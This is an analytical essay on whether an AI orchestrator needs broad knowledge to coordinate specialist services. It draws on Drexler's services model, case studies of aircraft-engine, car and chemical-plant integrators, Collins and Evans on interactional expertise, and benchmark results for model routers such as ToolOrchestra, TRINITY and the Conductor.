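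Suppose problems vary evenly and independently in chemical and financial difficulty. One service can cope with 90% of the range in chemistry and 50% in finance, and another has the opposite strengths. Each service alone solves 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of problems. Both can solve the 25% that are easy in both respects, so if the second service tries whatever the first one fails at, it adds 20%, for a total of 65%. If somebody could combine the chemistry of one with the finance of the other, the total would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

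An orchestrator that knew neither field could reach 65% by trying the services in turn. The remaining 16% of problems require combining partial solutions from each service. Either the orchestrator combines them, which probably requires some understanding of both fields, or the services have to combine them jointly.

### Drexler's manager

Drexler thought that managing across tasks has only "limited overlap" with the knowledge each task requires, because many blocks of specialized knowledge depend very little on one another. One person can therefore study organic chemistry while another studies finance, without either waiting for the other. He also saw little to gain from merging their daily work. An engineer who put it all into one opaque system would reproduce the same divisions inside it, hidden from view.

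These are good reasons to expect specialists, but we can infer less from them about what the manager needs to know. On an ordinary day, a chemical plant may work much like Parnas's program. The purchasing department has to know how much solvent to order and what grade, but not what the solvent does. But suppose the department switches to a cheaper solvent that meets the written specification and contains an impurity the specification doesn't mention. The impurity slowly fouls the reactor. The engineers find a blocked pipe and the accountants find a saving, and neither group has reason to talk to the other. A manager who knows some chemistry might connect the two, though one who knows none might still call everyone into a meeting, which requires knowing who knows what but not knowing about solvents.

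Drexler was writing about day-to-day tasks. Garicano's manager, however, deals with exceptions, and Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes. The overlap could be small on most days but much larger on the few when the manager's decisions matter most. Drexler's claim is therefore plausible for an orchestrator that forwards routine work, but weaker for one that has to sort out what went wrong.

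His example from machine learning has the same limitation. A mixture of experts is a neural network in which a managing component sends each piece of the input to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. In a 2017 translation system, the managing component chose several experts from a pool of thousands for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the experts came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning these roles. The managing component can't translate anything by itself, so the example does show that a component can forward work well without having the skills to do it. But engineers trained it together with its experts, as parts of one network, and it can't check an expert's output. An orchestrator that calls services from several companies lacks that shared training, and people may expect it to notice mistakes.

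### When the objection holds

A caller can use a service without knowing what its maker knows if the interface is stable, the output can be checked, and the task can be stated in advance. Chess engines meet all three conditions. The notation rarely changes, anyone who knows the rules can see who won, and a request for the best move in a given position fully states the task. Many other services meet only some of these conditions.

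When an interface changes without warning, an uninformed caller may not notice. Suppose the battery service in the building example switches its input unit from kilowatt-hours to megajoules. The manager's 20-kilowatt-hour battery should now be entered as 72, but the orchestrator still sends 20, which describes a battery of less than 6 kilowatt-hours. The simulation runs normally and reports a disappointing but believable saving. An orchestrator that knew what such batteries usually save might catch the error. So might an automatic daily test that sends the service a case with a known answer, and once somebody has written the test, running it takes no knowledge of batteries. Unstable interfaces are a weak reason to build an orchestrator with broad knowledge, because ordinary engineering can deal with most of them.

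Being unable to check the output is more damaging. Garicano's arrangement works because workers know when they are stuck, and *The Turing Valley* likewise assumes that a solver learns from the attempt whether it can solve the problem. An AI service may return a wrong answer that looks like a right one. In the earlier example with 50 workers, 10 of every 50 problems need the manager. If the workers notice only half of their failures, they send out 5 wrong answers as if they were correct.

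The manager could check everything instead. If a check takes as long as a question, one manager can serve only 1/0.1 = 10 workers, whether they solve 80% or 95% of their problems. The manager must also know enough to recognize mistakes in common problems as well as rare ones, so the argument from absorptive capacity largely applies again.

An independent check can restore the objection. A proof checker, for example, can confirm a mathematical proof for a caller who doesn't understand it. Where no such check exists, the caller can rely on the service's track record, as most patients do with surgeons. This raises Hayek's difficulty about choosing experts again, since somebody has to know enough to compile the record. Even a good record can't show whether a particular answer is one of the service's rare mistakes.

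Some tasks cannot be fully stated in advance because they become clear only while somebody is doing them. A parent who uses a chess engine to play against a small child probably wants a game the child will enjoy and might win. The strongest move is then a bad answer, although the engine has done what it was built to do. Drexler expected that services for creating new services would need a fuller specification of the task, which is hardest to give when the task is unfamiliar.

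Firms have the same trouble with contracts. Love describes Richard Langlois's argument that two firms can trust each other in almost every respect and still disagree about what their contract requires, because they have different views of an uncertain future. Sometimes the only solution is common ownership. An orchestrator can often avoid going that far by revising its request after each result, but only if it understands the result well enough to see what is missing. If it doesn't, the nearest equivalent to common ownership is to give the whole task to the kind of generalist Drexler hoped to do without, a single model that knows both the client's aims and the specialist's field.

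## How much firms know about the parts they buy

Companies that build complicated products have long had to decide how much to know about the parts they buy. A systems integrator is a firm that designs a product such as a car or a jet engine and coordinates the specialist suppliers of its parts. If steps 3 and 4 hold for firms, an integrator needs to know its suppliers' fields, and that knowledge makes it broadly capable. If they don't, an integrator should be able to let its expertise in a part lapse once a supplier makes it.

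In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (2001), Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt studied the control systems of aircraft engines and concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need to know about more than the parts they make themselves.

### Engine controls and gearboxes

An engine's control system regulates how the engine runs, for example by adjusting the flow of fuel. Early control systems were hydromechanical, meaning they worked through fluid pressure and moving parts. As this technology matured, engineers came to understand the connections between the controls and the rest of the engine well enough to specify them in writing. In the 1980s, digital electronics began to replace hydromechanical systems. Digital controls took over tasks that pilots had done and interacted with more parts of the engine and the aircraft. Electronics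 was also advancing much faster than the older technology.

Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, uses joint research with Brusoni and Pavitt to describe how three engine makers sourced their control systems. The companies, anonymized as A, B and C, held about 90% of the world market for large airliner engines. Company A had outsourced its hydromechanical controls as they matured, brought the digital ones in-house, and then sold its internal supplier in 1996. After the sale, it still designed the overall control system, fitted the components into the engine and followed developments in electronics. Company B used its own exclusive supplier throughout. Company C had always bought its controls from independent suppliers.

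Company C started with little relevant knowledge, so it took longer than its rivals to recognize what was happening in digital electronics and then had trouble integrating the new controls. It built up its own understanding of digital electronics rather than buying a supplier. From 1990 it also set up long-term research partnerships with universities, and it eventually caught up.

The work that Company C kept varied by component. For hardware, it could write just the specifications and leave design and manufacture to suppliers. It also specified the interface software, which checks signals, detects faults and exchanges data with the aircraft, but left others to write it. It wrote the core software that governs the engine. The company wanted to understand the components well enough to specify, assess and test them, but never tried to learn to design and make them all. This is evidence against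 a strong version of step 4, in which a coordinator must be able to do everything its specialists do. But writing the core software is some of the hardest specialist work, so the case doesn't show that general familiarity is enough.

Engine makers seemed able to give up their knowledge of gearboxes safely, because the technologies were stable, the gearbox's connection to the engine was well understood, and competent specialists had taken over its design and manufacture. Then, in the 1990s, the engine makers developed much larger engines for the Boeing 777. Company A treated its gearbox supplier as a partner, and engineers from both firms worked in the same place. Company B used an internal supplier, and Company C relied on an ordinary contract.

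The gearboxes of A and C both had problems. In one engine, bearings seized for lack of lubrication, and two airlines grounded their Airbus A330s. In the other, debris in the bearings led an airline to suspend some transatlantic flights. Company B's engine performed well. Prencipe argues that the engines' unprecedented size created interactions that neither A and C nor their suppliers could manage, because each side had kept to its own part of the work for years. Company C's technical director told him that the company had "lost the ability to integrate them".

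Three engines are too few to rule out other explanations, such as Company B having a better supplier. Still, Company A's close partnership with a specialist did not make up for the knowledge the engine maker itself had lost.

### When integrators need to know more than they make

Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons for integrators to keep knowledge of parts they don't make. One is that the technologies in a product may improve at different rates. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) gives the example of laptops, whose processors had improved enormously while their batteries had not. A faster processor is of limited use if it drains the battery, so somebody has to know enough about both to balance them.

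Parts may also interact in ways that nobody can fully predict. How much a car vibrates at a given speed depends on its body, chassis, engine and drive-train together. Even if each supplier delivers a part that meets its specification, the assembled car may be unpleasant to drive.

Brusoni and Pavitt (2003), in *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities*, match each combination of these conditions with a form of coordination and an industry:

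| | Interactions among parts are predictable | Interactions among parts are unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Technologies change at an even rate** | Separate firms trade through the market (personal computers) | Independent suppliers work under a knowledgeable integrator (cars) |
| **Technologies change at uneven rates** | Independent suppliers work under a knowledgeable integrator (hard disk drives) | One firm does the research, design and production (mobile phone systems) |

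In the two middle cases, the integrator does not own its suppliers, and its authority comes largely from what it knows. Suppliers accept its decisions on problems they can't solve themselves because they believe it understands the whole product better than they do. Brusoni and Prencipe warn that an integrator that cuts too many engineers loses this authority, because suppliers stop assuming it knows what it is doing. An AI service, by contrast, will usually carry out an orchestrator's instructions even if the orchestrator is ignorant. The orchestrator therefore has one less reason to be knowledgeable and one less source of warning that its instructions are bad.

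Hard disk drives illustrate why an integrator might keep knowledge it has no immediate use for. While the design of drives was stable, Fujitsu and its competitors bought components from outside suppliers, but Fujitsu, unlike them, kept researching materials, components and the drive as a whole. When a new kind of read head changed how the parts had to work together, Fujitsu handled the change best.

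The framework is less precise than the table suggests. Brusoni and Prencipe's version has rows for low and high rates of change instead of even and uneven ones. A high rate isn't necessarily an uneven one, because technologies can all change quickly at the same pace. It matters which version is right when applying the framework to AI services, since nearly all of them are changing quickly.

The history of jet engines may not fit the framework either. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, notes that electronic controls arrived gradually during what Brusoni and colleagues treat as the hydromechanical period. Engines' power systems advanced in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and power systems again in the 1990s. If the two technologies always advanced alternately, their progress was uneven throughout, so unevenness can't explain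 why relations between firms changed when they did. This criticism weakens the explanation more than it weakens the observation that engine makers kept knowledge of controls they had outsourced.

The table can be hard to apply in practice, because an integrator may learn which cell it is in only when something breaks. Until the larger engines arrived, the gearbox's interactions with the engine looked predictable, and a manager consulting the table would have seen little reason to keep gearbox expertise.

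Services can interact in the same way. In the building example, a battery and pre-cooling both save money by moving electricity use into cheaper hours. Suppose the battery alone would save $10 a day and pre-cooling alone $6. Together they might save only $12, because the battery has already covered some of the expensive hours. An orchestrator that used a separate service to estimate each saving and added the results would get $16. OptAgent avoids this error by simulating the building with both changes in place. A model of the whole system can therefore replace some of the orchestrator's knowledge of how parts interact, if someone has built one that covers the important interactions.

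### What patents reveal about breadth

Interviews can show that engineers value broad knowledge, but researchers usually measure it by counting patents. Prencipe used an index that divides a company's share of the industry's patents in one field by its share of all the industry's patents. A company with 12% of the gearbox patents and 10% of all patents scores 1.2. A score above 1 means the company specializes in the field more than its competitors do.

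| Company | Controls, 1977–86 | Controls, 1987–96 | Gearboxes, 1977–86 | Gearboxes, 1987–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.31 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Company C's rise in controls is consistent with a firm building up knowledge of parts it bought. The gearbox figures give weaker support to Prencipe's conclusion that Companies A and C had lost the relevant knowledge, because Company A's score rose and ended only slightly below Company B's. The index can also mislead because it is relative. A company's gearbox score falls if its other patenting grows faster, even when it patents more gearbox inventions than before.

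Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025), in *Cross-Border Innovation for Global Value Chain Orchestration*, studied the same industry with far more data. They mapped 829 links between firms from 2002 to 2014 and collected 280,093 patents. They counted five companies as orchestrating firms: Pratt & Whitney, GE Aviation, Rolls-Royce, Safran and CFM International, a joint venture of GE and Safran. The other firms were mainly their suppliers, partners and subsidiaries. They measured a firm's technological scope as the number of technology classes its patents fell into during a period, divided by the total for all the firms.

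The orchestrating firms had an average scope of 0.0217, about eleven times the others' average of 0.0020. The statistical test of this difference is hard to interpret because the reported test statistic, about 1.2, is too small for the probability reported with it. In a separate regression that controlled for research spending, size, profits, exports and network position, the difference was statistically significant but only 0.005, about a quarter of the raw gap. Controlling for network position may have removed some of the difference due to orchestration, since an orchestrating firm is at the center of its network almost by definition.

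The regression did not control for how many patents each firm had. A firm with more patents usually covers more classes, so part of the gap may reflect the number of patents.

Turkina and colleagues also conclude that the gap widened as engines became more complex. Partnerships in their data did rise from 15 in 2002–05 to 135 in 2010–14, and the average patent came to cover more classes. But their regression estimates a single difference between orchestrating firms and the rest for the whole period, so it cannot show whether the gap widened.

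*Exploring the Miracle*, by Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe, finds the same general pattern in patents for aircraft structures, systems and instruments, and concludes that systems integrators have to hold the broadest knowledge. The patents show that integrators have broad knowledge, but they don't establish that integrators need it, because a rich firm at the top of an industry might have broad knowledge simply because it can afford to. Establishing a need would require comparing how well integrators with broad and narrow knowledge coordinate.

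Patents are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. They understate what a firm knows, because it can understand a part thoroughly without inventing anything, or keep its inventions secret. They also set too high a standard, because a patent requires somebody to have advanced the field, while an orchestrator may only need to follow it.

### Clients who know too little

Japanese car makers offer a more direct comparison, because several of them buy the same kind of part from the same supplier. In *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, Takeishi asked nine suppliers about 45 projects in which the supplier had done the detailed design. For each project, the supplier's engineer rated how much the car maker's engineers knew and how good the component was. Takeishi compared each project with the same supplier's other projects, so differences between suppliers could not explain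 the results.

Components turned out better when the client knew more. On ordinary projects, architectural knowledge (how parts fit and work together) mattered most. Component knowledge, such as how the part works, what it costs and how to manufacture it, had an effect half as large, and that effect was not statistically significant. When the supplier was using new technology, component knowledge mattered more, because the client needed it to help solve problems that neither side had met before. One supplier's sales manager described a customer that couldn't evaluate the latest version of a component and had always lagged behind its competitors in adopting new technology.

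This is some of the best evidence for a weaker version of step 3, in which coordinating familiar work takes knowledge of how the pieces fit, and deep knowledge of each piece becomes important when the work is new. But the sample is small, and the suppliers chose which projects to report. The same person rated both the client's knowledge and the component's quality, so a pleasant working relationship could have raised both scores.

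Car makers that outsourced more design work tended to lose knowledge, including some architectural knowledge, because their engineers had fewer chances to learn by doing. When Takeishi asked one company how its engineers learned about a newly assigned component, the answer was, "They learn from suppliers." The company that scored best on both kinds of knowledge moved engineers between related components, ran internal classes, and had engineers write down what they had learned. An AI orchestrator's knowledge would fall out of date as the services it used improved, but it would not fade through lack of practice, because a model's knowledge stays fixed unless somebody retrains it.

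Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Takeishi cites a survey in which about 22% of American suppliers of car subsystems complained that their customers lacked technical knowledge, compared with 9% of Japanese suppliers and 5% of Toyota's. According to Prencipe, the same research found that American car makers could not easily have replicated 63% of their suppliers' development work, compared with 39% for Japanese car makers. Japanese car makers were doing well at the time, but they differed from American ones in many other ways.

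A car maker can also outsource too much. In 2011, Francesco Zirpoli and Markus Becker published a study of one that had outsourced much of its design and engineering. Turkina and colleagues cite the study as evidence that integrators without architectural knowledge suffer delays, declining quality and difficulty expanding production.

Chemical companies hire engineering contractors to design and build their plants. Brusoni and Pavitt report a comparison of more than 3,000 projects from 1985 to 1997, adjusted for size and for how new the technology was. It covered cost overruns, engineering and construction time, and the time needed to get the plant running. Projects that contractors ran alone from the beginning did worst overall, and those that chemical companies ran alone were not outstanding. The best results came from joint teams in which contractors joined early and whoever had the most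 relevant expertise led.

Companies may have left whole projects to contractors because they were already short of experienced staff, which would make the contractors look worse than they were. Even so, the success of joint teams fits poorly with step 3, which puts the knowledge in a single orchestrator. The chemical companies kept expertise in the difficult stages, such as modeling reactions and choosing catalysts, and relied on contractors for much of the rest.

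Software companies also keep up with fields they have outsourced. Tiwana and Keil (2007), in *Does peripheral knowledge complement control?*, call it puzzling that some firms do research in areas they have outsourced completely, since outsourcing is meant to let a firm concentrate on what it does best. A common explanation is that this knowledge helps the client control its supplier. A client that understands software can set sensible targets and is less likely to accept poor work. This reason is separate from the need to cope with unpredictable interactions, and would apply even if the outsourced job were unrelated to any other.

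### Industries where integrators can know less

Personal computers are the standard example of a product whose assembler can know little about the parts. Connections between components follow published standards, so the assembler can buy a drive from one supplier and memory from another and expect them to work together. Brusoni and Prencipe write that a network of suppliers like this needs no systems integrator. If a part disappoints, the assembler can switch to a competitor's without understanding what was wrong with the original.

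Electronics firms also hand their designs to contract manufacturers, who do the detailed engineering and production. Timothy Sturgeon found that the division of work between firms tends to fall where they can specify a product formally. Firms exchange mostly codified information with each other and rely on unwritten understanding internally. He saw contract manufacturing spreading in industries as varied as clothing, toys and brewing. The companies that hire these manufacturers still know how to design their products, so they mainly give up knowledge of how to make them.

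Chemical plants show that modular products don't always allow this. They consist of many standard units that are easy to buy from specialized suppliers, but deciding which plant to build is still difficult. Companies that handed over all the engineering became poor clients who couldn't specify what they needed or step in when something went wrong.

How broad an orchestrator's knowledge needs to be depends on its task. An orchestrator that converts a file or looks up an exchange rate is closer to the computer assembler, while one that helps design a new drug is closer to the chemical company, even if every service it calls has a well-defined interface.

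### Talking about the work without doing it

Most of these studies treat knowledge as a quantity, but for step 4 the kind of knowledge matters as much. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists about their field without being able to do that work. In their account, people acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists over a long time. Textbooks aren't enough, because specialists take much of what they know for granted and never write it down.

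Collins had spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he had never done research in their field. In 2006 he described a test of how well he had learned their language. He and one of these physicists each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The test shows that a person can discuss a science convincingly without practicing it, although writing a few answers is much less demanding than running a laboratory.

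Managing a laboratory is closer to orchestration. In 2007 Collins and Gary Sanders, a physicist who had managed the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, discussed how directors of large science projects make technical decisions in fields where they have never done research. Drawing on interviews with two directors, they argued that directors combine interactional expertise with what they called referred expertise, meaning experience from one field applied to another. A particle physicist has seen how experiments run late and how experts disagree, and can use that experience when managing astronomers.

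If this is right, a person can coordinate specialists without being able to replace any of them, and step 4 is too strong. But the account is based largely on what two successful directors said about their own work. Both had also been scientists, so their experience doesn't show that a manager with no contributory expertise in any field could do the job.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anybody could master a field's language without practicing the field. He thought practitioners learn to make fine distinctions through experience, and that an outsider's talk will fail where those distinctions matter. Collins pointed to color-blind people, who spend their lives among people who see color. In his experiments, they could usually pass as having normal color vision when answering written questions. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, presumably because they had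 not grown up hearing people talk about it.

These experiments address Dreyfus's doubt about language better than a related doubt about judgment. A color-blind electrician might talk fluently about red and green wires and still connect the wrong ones. Similarly, an orchestrator might be able to discuss a specialist's report but be unable to tell that it was wrong.

Other critics think Collins and Evans set the standard too high. In 2014 the philosophers Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argued that people from different fields can collaborate productively with less than full fluency, and can learn what they need in ways other than long immersion. If they are right, coordination requires less breadth of knowledge. Their argument also fits Takeishi's finding that clients on ordinary projects mostly needed to know how the parts fitted together.

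The engine makers fit this view less well, because they held patents on the controls they bought. Some of their employees were evidently contributing to the field as well as talking about it. Company C may have needed people who could invent, or it may have employed them because inventing was the best way to stay informed.

How well the distinction carries over to AI depends on the field. A person who can talk about surgery may be unable to perform it, because surgery takes trained hands. Programming, mathematics and much of law consist largely of writing and reasoning, the same skills needed to discuss them. A language model that could talk competently with specialists in those fields could probably do much of their work too. For an orchestrator built on such a model, the gap between knowing enough to coordinate the work and being able to do it may be narrowest where the work is mostly text.

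## Choosing which service to call

Routing means deciding which service receives a task or subtask. Engineers have built many routers and scored them on questions with known answers, so routing is a good test of steps 3 and 4 on machines. If choosing well takes broad competence, a small model that can't answer hard questions should also be bad at picking a service that can.

### Tasks and services on one map

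To match a task with a service, a router needs a description of each and a way to compare them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed training a neural network to represent both as embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products this way. Each task's embedding would be close to those of the services that can do it. It would reflect whether the task involves vision, planning or language, what subject it concerns, what kind of output the client wants, and how quickly they want it.

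Suppose the map has only two directions, chemistry and law. A client asks whether anybody has patented a certain solvent, and the network places this task at 0.8 for chemistry and 0.6 for law. To compare the task with a service, the router multiplies the task's chemistry number by the service's, does the same for law, and adds the two results.

| Service | Chemistry | Law | Match with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
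| Reaction predictor | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Contract checker | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Patent searcher | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The router picks the patent searcher. It can make this calculation without being able to search patents, predict a reaction or read a contract. It needs a record of what each service can do, which is a form of the knowledge of who knows what that Cohen and Levinthal valued in firms.

Identifying which field a task belongs to takes more understanding than then matching it to a service. If the client asks, "Can we sell this without paying anyone?", the network has to recognize that the question is about patents. Routing therefore seems to need knowledge of many fields, but that knowledge can be shallow.

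Descriptions can also be wrong. Two patent-search services may have the same description even though one misses most Japanese patents, and a map based on descriptions would put them in the same place. Drexler pointed out that the links between tasks and services could include performance measurements. If the map were trained on those measurements, distance on it would come to predict how well a service does a task. The weaker service would move away from tasks about Japanese companies, even if nobody knew why it failed at them.

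The number of services is not much of an obstacle. Drexler cited an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest neighbors among more than 10 million points in milliseconds on one processor. If a task lands far from every service on the map, a suitable service may not exist yet, and the router can pass the task to a service that develops new ones.

### Training a small model to call larger ones

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained Orchestrator-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to call tools and much larger models. They started from an openly available model, Qwen3-8B. Given a question, Orchestrator-8B reasons about it, writes a call, and reads the result, repeating these steps for up to 50 turns. In the main tests, it could search the web or a local collection of documents, run code, or call other language models. Some of these models specialized in mathematics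 or programming, and others were generalists, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

Each service came with a written description. To describe a language model, Su and colleagues ran it on 10 randomly chosen training tasks, then had another model summarize its performance. According to its summary, Qwen3-32B was strong in biology and mixed in chemistry, with particular trouble naming compounds exactly. Ten tasks are limited evidence for such detailed judgments, but the orchestrator could also learn from calling each model.

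It gained that experience through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Only right answers earned a reward, and its size depended on how much the attempt cost, how long it took, and how much it used the tools the user preferred.

Suppose the model makes three attempts at a question for a user who weights correctness at 1 and cost at 0.5, and cares about nothing else. One attempt costs 20 cents and fails. The other two succeed, for 10 cents and 40 cents. The cheapest attempt gets full marks for cost and the most expensive gets none, so the two successes earn 1.5 and 1. The failure earns 0, which makes the average 0.83. Training compares each attempt with this average, so it makes the cheap success much more likely, the expensive one slightly more likely, and the failure less likely.

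Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their costs across training examples so that the model wouldn't learn to depend on a fixed set.

One of Su and colleagues' tests used the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a PhD-level exam covering mathematics, the natural sciences, the humanities and other fields. The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and their writers tried to make them impossible to answer with a simple web search. The table gives the percentage that each model answered correctly when it had only search and code, when it could also call other models, and when it had a different set of models to call.

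| Model in charge | Search and code only | Plus the main pool of models | Plus a different pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.7 | 30.6 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 16.4 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | 37.1 | 22.0 |

Qwen3-8B could answer hardly any of these questions by itself, but after training, as Orchestrator-8B, it coordinated other models well enough to beat GPT-5 equipped with search and code tools. Across this exam and a second benchmark, Orchestrator-8B cost an average of 9.2 cents per question, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5. This is good evidence that an orchestrator can choose which service to call without being able to do that service's work.

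Giving the untrained model other models to call raised its score from 4.7% to 30.6%, about four-fifths of the total improvement. Training added another 6.5 points.

How often the untrained models called GPT-5 seems to explain much of their ranking. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.1 each called GPT-5 about six times per task, and all scored above 30% on the exam. Llama-3.3-70B called GPT-5 only 1.8 times per task and another copy of itself 4.8 times. It scored 19.7%, well below Qwen3-8B, which is about a ninth of its size. Sending hard questions to the strongest model available takes almost no knowledge of chemistry or history. Orchestrator-8B did better than any of the untrained models while calling GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task, so it had evidently learned to choose its calls more selectively.

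Broad knowledge doesn't by itself make a model a good router. GPT-5 knew the subjects well enough to score highest of all when it had only search and code, but it did much worse when it had other models to call. It mostly called GPT-5-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of itself. In a preliminary trial on 300 of the exam's questions, 98% of its calls to other models went to GPT-5-mini or to another copy of GPT-5. The instructions in that trial asked for the best results at the lowest cost, so GPT-5 may have been trying to save money.

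### Where the missing breadth came from

The main pool contained GPT-5, so Orchestrator-8B could call a generalist for the breadth it lacked. The experiment shows that the generalist doesn't have to be the component in charge, but not that a system can do without one.

Su and colleagues then replaced the language models in the pool with a new set, almost all of them models that Orchestrator-8B had never called in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, which suggests that it had relied heavily on GPT-5. But it still beat every other orchestrator and did slightly better than the 19.8% that Claude Opus 4.1 had scored with search and code alone. Its skill at choosing therefore carried over to new services. However, the new pool, like the old one, contained generalists, and a real test of Drexler's model would need a pool of only narrow services.

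Knowledge also entered the system during training, when GPT-5 graded the answers and another model wrote the descriptions of the services. A firm would rely on its own expertise to recognize useful knowledge, but Orchestrator-8B could learn from its grades which calls tended to lead to right answers. Grades can substitute for prior knowledge only when somebody has the right answers to compare with, and no answer key exists for deciding which service would write the best 10-year plan for a hospital.

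Qwen3-8B had also already learned from text on a huge range of subjects, so it could understand a question about protein folding or medieval law well enough to pass it on. Its knowledge was broad and shallow, similar to the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans described but probably less deep.

### Even smaller coordinators

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has tested how small a coordinator can be. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They discarded the text it wrote and kept its hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network that represents what it has read. A single added layer uses those numbers to choose which of seven larger models to call and whether that model should plan, do the work or check it. The researchers trained fewer than 20,000 parameters in all, on the principle that the coordinator "need not be as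 capable as the underlying agents".

They trained those parameters by trial and error. The method makes many slightly different versions of the coordinator, scores each on whether the final answers are right, and combines the best into the starting point for the next round.

A coordinator this small can work because the hidden states already differ by type of task. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use them to identify, without error, which of four benchmarks a question came from. This knowledge is coarse, closer to telling mathematics from programming than to telling one branch of algebra from another.

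Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to coordinate the same seven models. The Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps, assigning a model and an instruction to each. Its prompt identified the models only by number, so it couldn't rely on their reputations. It learned what each model was good at from the grades its answers received on 960 training problems.

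Both coordinators were then tested on three benchmarks not used in their training: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), BigCodeBench (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Each model in the pool could write only a limited amount of text per call. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Best single model | TRINITY | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
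| BigCodeBench | 35.8 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

TRINITY's lead over the best single model is small. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a gain of 3.3 points is one more right answer. The Conductor's lead is larger, but the limit on text probably helped it, because it could spread a long solution over several calls. Without the limit, the Conductor scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 and GPT-5 alone scored 90.8%.

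Nielsen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of model contributed by comparing the Conductor with a version that sent every step to GPT-5. Across the three benchmarks, again without the limit, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%, the Conductor using only GPT-5 averaged 69.8%, and the full Conductor averaged 72.9%, so choosing among models added about 3 points. The benefit came on science and programming, where other models in the pool were better than GPT-5, and there was none in mathematics.

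Choosing also seems to take less capability than giving instructions. A Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same models in the same proportions as the larger one. It still scored lower, which Nielsen and colleagues traced to its weaker instructions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model, were also tested as conductors without training for the role. Both have far more knowledge of science and programming than a model with 7 billion parameters, but neither took account of Claude Sonnet 4's weakness on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, or of GPT-5's weakness on BigCodeBench. When GPT-5 could choose from all seven models, it sometimes assigned the final check to a weak one that spoiled the format of a correct answer. Knowing a subject is different from knowing which models are good at it, and a model's training data may contain little about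 models released around the same time.

Broad knowledge was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. The trained Conductor beat Gemini by 13.6 points on LiveCodeBench, but its training set included an older version of that benchmark. Across the three benchmarks that were new to it, its average lead was less than 1 point, and Gemini was very slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Gemini chose from only the three strongest models and could retry after a formatting mistake. But it suggests that a small coordinator's advantage comes largely from practice on similar problems, and that broad knowledge can make up for a lack of practice.

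### How fine the choice can be

Most routers are simpler than these coordinators. They send each question to one language model in a pool and return its answer. The router predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, subtracts a penalty for cost if cost matters, and picks the model with the highest score. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success and another has an 80% chance at a fifth of the price. The router picks the first if only accuracy counts, and the second if cost is weighted heavily.

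One of the oldest methods, nearest-neighbor, predicts how well each model will answer a new question by finding the most similar past questions and counting how many the model answered correctly. This is close to what Drexler had in mind. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that hardly anything beats it. Its average accuracy was 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best router.

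On each benchmark, even the best routers fell between 10 and 30 points short of an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer when there is one. Most of the shortfall came from questions that few models could answer. In one pool of nine models, questions that three or fewer got right made up 14% of the total but about 65% of the shortfall. The routers had mostly learned which models were better on average, and they kept picking those even when only a weaker model had the right answer.

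Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, found the same problem in a pool of 20 small models. When at most three of the models could answer a question, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than a quarter of the time. Overall, the top routers did about as well as a rule that assigns each benchmark to the model that is best at it. In a second pool of 13 leading models, several routers, including a commercial one, did no better than always using the best single model. Adding more models to a pool brought smaller and smaller gains, and choosing a few carefully worked better.

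*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (August 2026) reports that the best routers score a few points above the best single model, while the oracle scores about 20 points higher still. The paper examines how much of this apparent opportunity anyone can certify, since an oracle gets credit for lucky guesses. If 10 models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and no router could predict which one. Lu and colleagues checked for this by asking each model the same questions 10 times and taking the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained. Luck that changes from one run to the next can't explain the remaining gap, but some of it may come from models that make the same lucky guess every time.

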